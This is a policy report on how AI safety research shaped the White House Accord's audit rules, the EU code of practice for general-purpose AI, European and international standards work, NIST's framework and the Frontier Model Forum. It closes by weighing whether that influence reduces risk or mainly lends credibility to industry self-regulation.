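
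The choice of standard is just as undecided, and the deadlines make it harder. Companies are supposed to hire an auditor a month before the deadline for setting the minimum standards that the auditor will apply. Those standards are internal, so at first each company may be audited against its own rules, much as in GovAI's compliance reviews. The signatories could agree on common rules at their regular meetings, but they would still be writing the rules used to audit them. Under AVERI's proposal, auditors would choose their own measures and judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policy.

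The Accord also does not specify how much the auditor can see. An auditor could conclude that a company's controls work after reading only documents the company selected, or after examining training records and questioning staff in private. A company could make the difference clear by stating an assurance level in its contract. The label "AAL-2" is distinctive, so its appearance in a contract or a standard would also be far better evidence of AVERI's influence than anything in the Accord. The label would not suit every signatory, because AVERI designed its scheme for models with private weights and Nvidia publishes the weights of many of its models.

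The board committee will receive the auditors' findings, but the Accord gives the public and the government no right to them. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details must stay secret. They would give the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and give outsiders a summary covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Without such a summary, a customer or journalist would learn only that an audit had taken place.

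Some of this may reach companies through the accounting profession. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC, a company that insures and certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Two of AIUC's staff helped write AVERI's paper, which is a documented connection between the research and commercial auditing, though the product covers only AI agents, not a whole frontier developer.

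### The first auditor

By 19 September, ten days before the Accord was signed, Anthropic had chosen the consultancy Accenture for third-party safety evaluations. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, describes the choice as the first step in Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development. The choice came before the Accord, so the Accord can't have caused it, though Anthropic may now count the arrangement towards its promise to hire an external auditor.

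The appointment also shows why the missing rules on independence matter. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude to other businesses, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the reputation of the models it will evaluate. Its evaluations may still be good, since a firm of its size can separate the teams involved and has less to fear from losing one client than a small specialist does. But AVERI's proposals would require Accenture to disclose the relationship and show how it protects its judgement, and the Accord does not. By early December, less than four weeks before the deadline, the other five companies had apparently not named their auditors.

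## The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Researchers may have had no part in the White House Accord, but they wrote the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it is certain how research reached the text. It is less clear how much the drafters could influence a text that companies were free to reject.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on the European market. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which is roughly large-scale harm from abilities at the frontier. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing and following the Code of Practice, or in some other way. The European Commission maintains that the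 code adds no duties of its own. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 such companies.

### Who drafted it, and how

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, called for participants in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Three members of the European Parliament had asked how the Commission was choosing them, and had no answer by the day it announced the names, as Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported. Four of the experts handled transparency and copyright. The other nine, in the Commission's list as reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), led the groups on safety:

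| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, independent |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Markus Anderljung, GovAI; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

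The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants discussed each draft in the working groups and sent written comments, and the chairs then revised the text. The process began with nearly 1,000 participants and ended with more than 1,400, who together sent over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission had hoped for a final version in April 2025 but published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

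Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The Commission's reason was that the code is mainly addressed to these companies (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). By late March 2025, a fourth round was due (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society groups and businesses that build on other companies' models until the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

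The companies' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign. The chairs had some leverage too, because the Commission would write common rules itself if the code proved inadequate. That fallback also limits how much credit the nine drafters can claim, because without them other experts or officials would still have written detailed European rules for frontier models.

The drafters were independent of the companies when the Commission appointed them, but some had close contact with the industry. GovAI was advising frontier developers on their safety frameworks in the same year that Anderljung helped write the rules for those frameworks. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies could comply with the rules. Rajkumar joined Anthropic, a signatory, within four months of the code's publication. Neither fact shows that anyone weakened a clause, but the Accord's critics would want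 rules about both the advisory work and the move to Anthropic.

### What changed between drafts

| Provision | Before the third draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Independent expert testing, in the first draft | Harder to avoid than in the second draft | Required, with two exceptions |
| Regular reassessment of models | At regular intervals | When circumstances call for it | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
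| Protection of whistleblowers | Explicit measures | Cut back | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Risks to fundamental rights | Wider range of risks in scope | On an optional list | Companies must consider them, but they are not among the four risks every company must assess |
| Performance indicators | Included | Removed | None |

Outside evaluation was the most contested of these. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that this went beyond the Act. Industry commenters objected that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that there were too few qualified evaluators. They also opposed giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and unrestricted access. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment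 to be the default, with an exemption only for a company that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

Critics disagreed about how the third draft handled external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered the draft's safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft" but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. cep, a European policy think tank, objected in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the draft severely restricted external audits. Both could be right if the second draft had greatly weakened the requirements for external assessment and the third only partly restored them.

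The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that uses no outside evaluator to explain to the AI Office which of the two exceptions applied. This is closer to what interface wanted than to industry's position, though many others also commented. The code also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, a definition the White House Accord lacks.

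After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where available. Models similar to ones already shown to be safe are exempt. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had a weaker right to publish its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely. But METR was examining the company's internal evidence, and the code's publication rule covers only tests of models on the market.

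Industry had asked for updates to depend on major changes in a model's risk instead of a regular schedule, and cep warned that the third draft had adopted this approach even though AI was developing exponentially. The final code partly addresses that complaint by restoring a regular update every six months. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

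Civil society groups had less success in influencing the choice of risks. CDT, a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act expressly covers harm to fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The final code tells companies to consider such harms when they look for risks, but the four risks it requires every company to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three were already standard in developers' safety frameworks. Companies were not keen to keep manipulation, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the final code.

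The chairs removed the performance indicators and made the reporting duties more specific instead, telling readers of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) not to expect the indicators back. They gave companies deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day the company learns its model was involved: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must also send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of event the five-day deadline covers.

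### Where the researchers' influence is clearest

The chapter's rules on corporate governance go furthest beyond what companies were already doing. Companies must assign four responsibilities. Executives who run research or products own the risks. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate, assures the board that the system is adequate, and a board committee oversees the system. This structure is the "three lines of defence" model plus board oversight, and it includes the second line, which the Accord leaves out.

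Jonas Schuett of GovAI had recommended that arrangement to AI developers in 2022, and one of his colleagues was vice-chair of the group that drafted these rules. The drafters could equally have taken the arrangement from banking. They are unlikely to have taken it from the developers, most of whom still had made no commitment to internal audit months after the code appeared, according to SaferAI's grades.

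RAND's influence is easier to prove. The code cites RAND's report on model weights as guidance that companies can measure their security against. It also requires companies to plan for outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. RAND had described its third category of attackers with the same number of people, the same timeframe and a $1 million budget, which is too close a match to be a coincidence.

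The security rules may also require more than some signatories have publicly promised. The code's definition of insider threats includes senior management and senior researchers, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. Anthropic has to reconcile the two, perhaps in documents that only the AI Office sees.

The drafters could only make requests where the Act gave them no power. In a statement published with the final code, they asked the Commission for regular reviews of the text, a reporting channel for whistleblowers, far more staff and a better test of which models count as systemic risks. They feared that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The Commission now promises a review at least every two years and has opened a whistleblower tool, but its guidance still gave the same threshold in July 2026.

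### From company practice to legal duty

In 2023, METR hoped that regulation would build on companies' voluntary policies, and the code does. Its central requirement is a safety framework, in which a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each level requires. The company must also test its model at set points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation, and allow a safety margin for errors and later improvements. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a version of each of these requirements. METR had proposed the idea to companies, and Anthropic's rivals adopted it after Anthropic did. All of them can now use such a framework as a way of meeting a legal duty.

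The drafters added measures that companies had seldom offered. A company must estimate when it will reach the next level of risk, review at least once a year whether it has kept to its framework, and record how and why it changes the framework. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements. Bengio had helped write one of those requirements, so he was partly describing his own work.

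A drawback of building on company practice is that the standard can fall if companies do less. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best methods, so if all of them stopped doing something, it would no longer be best practice. The drafters partly guarded against this by requiring frameworks, evaluations and several other methods to be "state of the art", which includes the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice. New research can therefore raise the standard without an amendment to the code, at least if the AI Office is willing to insist on it.

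Companies also still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed with a model only if they determine that it meets them. In February 2026, Anthropic, already a signatory, withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, and nothing in the code plainly forbade that. Anthropic does have to justify its criteria to the AI Office. It seems hard to do so by arguing that competitors would go ahead anyway, because the code requires companies to assess the risks that stem from their own models.

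### Who signed and what they changed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the AI Act still applies to them.

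xAI's choice suggests that it found the safety chapter the easiest to accept, perhaps because developers were already promising much of what it contains.

The known changes since then are mostly to companies' documents. In July 2026, OpenAI followed its separate governance framework with an explanation of how its safety work fits the code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Google DeepMind added its short section on governance. Mistral AI is harder to assess. It signed the code, but in late 2025 METR still listed it among the companies with no published framework. This isn't necessarily a breach, since a company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

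Companies may also be unsure what some of the rules require. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the four governance responsibilities with a detailed checklist, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Companies probably most need explanations of the parts of the chapter that draw least on company practice.

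### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

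The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and that its formal powers are for cases where these are not enough. It has held these dialogues since 2025 to improve how companies assess and reduce risk, but it doesn't identify any practice that a company improved as a result.

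The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. By early December, the AI Office had apparently not fined anyone under these rules.

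Staffing may be the tightest constraint on enforcement. The drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but the office's model evaluation unit had 36 when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission was still facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so its staff are the only outsiders who can check compliance with much of the code.

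## Formal standards bodies: CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and NIST

The European code took about a year to write, but formal standards take much longer. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards meant to support the AI Act, more than five years after their AI committee, JTC 21, began work. A researcher who joins such a committee may work for years without public credit, but the finished text can carry legal weight in every EU country.

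### From proposal to legal effect

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. A standard starts as a proposal, usually from one of these members, and the others vote on whether to take it up. Experts in a working group write a draft, the national bodies comment on it, and the experts revise it until it is ready for a vote. At ISO, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 32 participating countries vote, for example, nine can block a draft that the other 23 support. Drafters therefore have good reason to settle objections early, sometimes by making the wording vaguer.

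European standards that support a law follow a similar path, which artificialintelligenceact.eu divides into six steps. The Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC draft it, national bodies collect comments in a public enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC's members vote formally on the draft. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

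A "harmonised" standard gains its legal effect only through that citation. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that it meets the requirements. Most providers of high-risk AI systems can assess their own compliance, so they will probably rely heavily on the standards.

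The standards being prepared cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or for running critical infrastructure. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The Commission refers developers to the code of practice instead, though following the code does not bring the same presumption. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), says the committee's standards apply late in the supply chain, close to where people use a system, while the code applies early, where companies develop the models. The committee's work therefore affects a frontier developer mainly when the developer's model becomes part of a high-risk product.

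### The case for taking part, and what it costs

Peter Cihon made an early case for bringing AI safety research into standards bodies in 2019, when he was affiliated with GovAI, then part of Oxford University. He argued that international standards could spread good practice beyond the reach of any single government's rules, because companies want access to foreign markets and world trade rules encourage governments to build on such standards. He also argued that standards could help rival developers trust one another. Cihon wanted researchers and AI companies to learn how the process works, join active committees, and develop their own standards in parallel. He accepted that standards could not achieve every policy goal.

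An international standard can spread a bad definition as easily as a good one, as JTC 21 found with ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and companies can hire an auditor to certify that they follow it. Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, large US companies pushed JTC 21 to use 42001 for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. ISO's definition of risk also concerns risk to the organisation, whereas the Act's concerns risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert told the campaigners that ISO's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

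The European Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard. The dispute had delayed the start of that work by more than a year. The episode supports Cihon's advice to get involved early, since the same expert said nobody had challenged the definition at ISO and IEC until it came up in JTC 21.

Taking part is expensive for a small institute. Experts usually join through a national body, which charges a membership fee, and they typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, said that following the meetings while gathering her side's comments was "a full-time job". The Commission first requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, and the draft on risk management went out for public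 enquiry in May 2026. An institute that assigned one full-time specialist to the work would have paid three years' salary by then.

The EU helps some participants with these costs. It gives four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups, between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year each for standards work of all kinds. SaferAI is not one of the four. Individual experts can apply for smaller grants from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project. Its page *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* covers the draft that SaferAI works on.

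### SaferAI and the risk management standard

SaferAI's James Gealy, who co-leads this draft, spent fifteen years in the space industry before moving into AI risk management. A project leader organises the drafting but needs the other experts in the working group to accept the text. The organisation for small businesses chairs the group.

The draft that CEN-CENELEC released in May 2026 does not name its contributors, so an outsider has to look for their influence in the text. Its main headings closely follow those of ISO 14971, an established standard on risk management for medical devices:

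| Draft AI standard, prEN 18228 | Medical device standard, ISO 14971 |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Risk management process | 4.1, same heading |
| 4.2 Management responsibilities | 4.2, same heading |
| 4.3 Competence of personnel | 4.3, same heading |
| 4.4 Risk acceptability criteria | No separate clause |
| 4.5 and 4.6 Risk management plan and file | 4.4 and 4.5, same headings |
| 5 Risk management process and AI system life cycle | No separate clause |
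| 6 and 7 Risk analysis, risk evaluation | 5 and 6, same headings |
| 8 Testing | No separate clause |
| 9 Risk control | 7, same heading |
| 10 Evaluation of overall residual risk | 8, same heading |
| 11 Risk management review | 9, same heading |
| 12 Pre-market and post-market activities | 10 Production and post-production activities |

So many identical headings in the same order are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and according to its introduction, the draft builds on established principles of product safety. Most of its structure therefore comes from the medical device field rather than from research on frontier AI.

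Clause 4.4, which the committee added to that structure, is the most likely place to find SaferAI's influence. It requires a provider to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI has long wanted frontier developers to do this, and gave them low grades on it. But the AI Act requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be acceptable, so the committee would have had to address the question even without SaferAI. Clause 8 fits Gealy's expertise, since he also edits the ISO/IEC document on testing language models, but the Act requires testing too. Outsiders cannot tell which words he proposed without the committee's minutes and earlier drafts.

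The draft also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which leaves the hardest decision to the provider. A company would set its own thresholds, though an annex discusses the evidence it could use to justify them. But when GovAI surveyed experts on thresholds for advanced AI, they generally agreed that several parties should set them.

By early December 2026, CEN-CENELEC's draft was not yet a standard. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments from 10 May to 9 July, but the German comment period ended only on 11 November. The committee still had to finish the text, and the Commission then had to assess it. A company might use the draft to prepare, but no legal duty could yet depend on it.

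Gealy's newest project may be more relevant to frontier developers. He leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, described in Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. Committees use preliminary work items to explore a topic before committing to write a standard.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, and added a few named in other people's posts or on conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current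 employees on the list.

The list is incomplete, because the Commission put the membership at more than 200. The campaigners saw no reason to expect the list to be biased, but consultants may advertise their committee work more than civil servants do. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39% (if none of the missing members came from one) and about 68% (if all of them did).

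In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged to the campaigners that industry still had a majority on the committee, and defended this on the grounds that standards are highly technical. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025, and the results are on a private platform. The two counts may differ partly because they classify people differently. A self-employed consultant could count as independent in the questionnaire, while the campaigners grouped all consultants with industry.

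CEN and CENELEC deny that the process is closed. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the committee as having the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. The two organisations also told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still keep working documents inside the standards bodies.

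The Ombudsman decided the campaigners' complaint on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that it reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more transparent. Public minutes would also let outsiders check what researchers such as Gealy had contributed.

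Membership figures are a poor guide to who writes the text. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work there and at most five did the writing. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can "set the frame". Large companies can also send people through several national delegations. Another expert recalled that participants from seven countries who made very similar points turned out to have the same manager. A small institute like SaferAI can't do that, but because so few people do the writing, one well-placed specialist could give it more influence than its size suggests.

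Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw draw a more drastic conclusion in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape these standards to suit themselves, and that the Commission should take charge of politically contested ones by issuing "common specifications". The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so.

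### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith blames the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in such a large committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling because they preferred to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with both explanations.

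In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can also publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves months, but a good objection from a small institute outside the drafting group could have no effect on the first version.

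The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. By then the EU had amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gained itself more time.

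A researcher who insists on a stricter clause may improve the standard, but the postponement means they may also help to delay the law that the standard supports.

### NIST's open consultation

NIST developed its AI Risk Management Framework much more openly. It asked the public for information in July 2021, published two drafts in 2022 and released the framework in January 2023. More than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments. They did not need a place on a national delegation, and NIST posted comments online, so anyone can compare them with the drafts. The framework is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map (work out how people will use a system and what could go wrong), measure and manage.

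In a passage that resembles the later safety frameworks, NIST advises that if an AI system poses catastrophic risks, its developer should safely stop developing and using it until the risks are manageable. NIST published this eight months before Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. No known document connects the two, but the idea of pausing was evidently already circulating when METR began asking companies to commit to it.

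Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's general framework for developers of large general-purpose models. Their profile, first published in November 2023 and updated in January 2025, explains what a developer should do under each of the framework's four functions. For example, a developer should decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable, have red teams test the model, and use the results when deciding whether to continue. A company that already uses NIST's framework can add the profile without learning a new system. But it would be hard to prove that a company had used the profile, because it could have taken the same measures from METR or a rival's policy.

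NIST also houses the government centre that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology director and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

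Closer ties to the White House might give the centre more power over developers. But if it stops publishing its work, outside researchers will find it harder to criticise its tests or see whether it has used their ideas.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers also write guidance through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the member companies fund it. Its technical reports cover subjects such as capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. The reports are not binding, but they work as informal standards because they describe practices that the main developers broadly agree on. Formal bodies have so far produced little that is specific to frontier models, and the auditors hired under the White House Accord will need some kind of standard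 to apply.

The Forum can work quickly because it needs agreement among only a few companies with similar interests. For the same reason, its reports are unlikely to recommend anything that a leading member strongly opposes. Outside researchers contribute through workshops and through studies funded by the AI Safety Fund. Unlike the national bodies in JTC 21, they have no vote on the result.

Researchers have more control over the informal standards they write, such as STREAM and AEF-1, but they have to persuade companies to use them. The Forum's members have already agreed to the practices in its reports, which could matter legally because the European code ties best practice to what the leading developers accept. A report from their association would therefore be good evidence of what the code requires.

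## Does the influence reduce risk or mainly lend credibility to self-regulation?

Researchers who contribute to a Frontier Model Forum report may make its members more careful, or help them decide for themselves what European law accepts as good practice. They may well do both. People who have tracked the influence of governance research on company policies since 2023 still disagree about which effect is larger, often citing the same documents.

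### The case for benefit

Karnofsky's case starts with how public commitments affect a developer's own staff. If a developer has said publicly that a model needs certain safeguards, its staff will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that this works even when the commitment is not ironclad. His main example is Anthropic's jailbreak defences.

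Company policies can also give lawmakers a starting point. Karnofsky hoped lawmakers would treat companies' existing practices as a "floor" if political support for regulation turned out to be strong. If support was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Paul Christiano, who helped METR develop the idea, argues in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that published policies let officials see what companies already do, let critics argue about specific safeguards, and give everyone experience with procedures that a law would need. He thought a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. But he did not think it could replace regulation, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he expected such policies to make regulation harder.

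Dario Amodei adds an argument about competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

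Amodei does not say which practices spread this way, and he is describing his own company's strategy, so his account is weak evidence by itself. Some copying does happen, since Microsoft used Google DeepMind's wording for one of its thresholds. But most developers published a safety framework only after governments had asked for one. Recruits, customers and journalists can also reward a company for a framework they can read, but they can't inspect the security behind it, so companies may compete harder over documents than over conduct.

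Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The strategy reduces risk overall only if the gain in rivals' safety outweighs the harm from faster progress, and nobody has good measurements of either. Competition can also lower standards, and might do so through the clauses that let OpenAI and DeepMind take account of competitors' weaker safeguards. By contrast, GovAI explains that Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the costs are comparable.

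### The case against

A safety measure can work and still help a company avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how this can happen with evaluations. Companies present the science of testing models as rigorous but "nascent", which gives lawmakers a reason to wait and makes the companies the technical authorities, since they have the models. Meanwhile, the companies offer voluntary commitments to act if a test shows danger. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's response to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, in which he called the state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had suggested that governments put their efforts into helping the tests mature.

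The tests are immature, as METR admitted in 2023, and its reviews of Anthropic's reports have since found serious weaknesses. A law that relied on one particular test could therefore have become outdated. Yew and Judge argue that the same technique can protect people and serve a company's interest in avoiding legislation. They do not claim that the techniques are ineffective or that the companies' stated reasons are necessarily false. Outside researchers are in an awkward position, because a company can quote their honest warnings about weak tests as a reason to delay legislation.

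A framework that thanks METR or cites RAND also looks more trustworthy than one a company wrote alone, and the company can keep the acknowledgement after removing the part the researchers influenced. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worried that talk of safety could give exploitative and harmful AI a "veneer of safety". When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how much the company had benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. His question is also a problem for the race to the top, because if a practice attracts recruits and the company then gives it up, most of the recruits will probably stay.

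In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in ten. Agenda-setting includes promoting a default approach to regulation. Some experts worried that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments were doing this.

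Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy, but they named 14 goals for regulation, so they might not have agreed on what capture would look like. They mostly feared weak rules or none. One suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would face new costs and it would not. Such a law would raise standards at the worst companies but protect the leading ones from stricter rules, so it is hard to count as evidence for either side.

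These figures show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits, most often attempts to control the narrative. News coverage is also incomplete, because journalists can only report the lobbying they find out about.

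### Do researchers soften their proposals?

A company can benefit from friendly research without pressuring anyone. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people whose sincere views already suit it, "rather than paying them to change their view". Similarly, a developer can take advice from institutes that think company policies are worth improving and ignore those that want to halt AI development. The advisers haven't softened anything, but the developer takes advice from, and publicly thanks, only one side of the debate.

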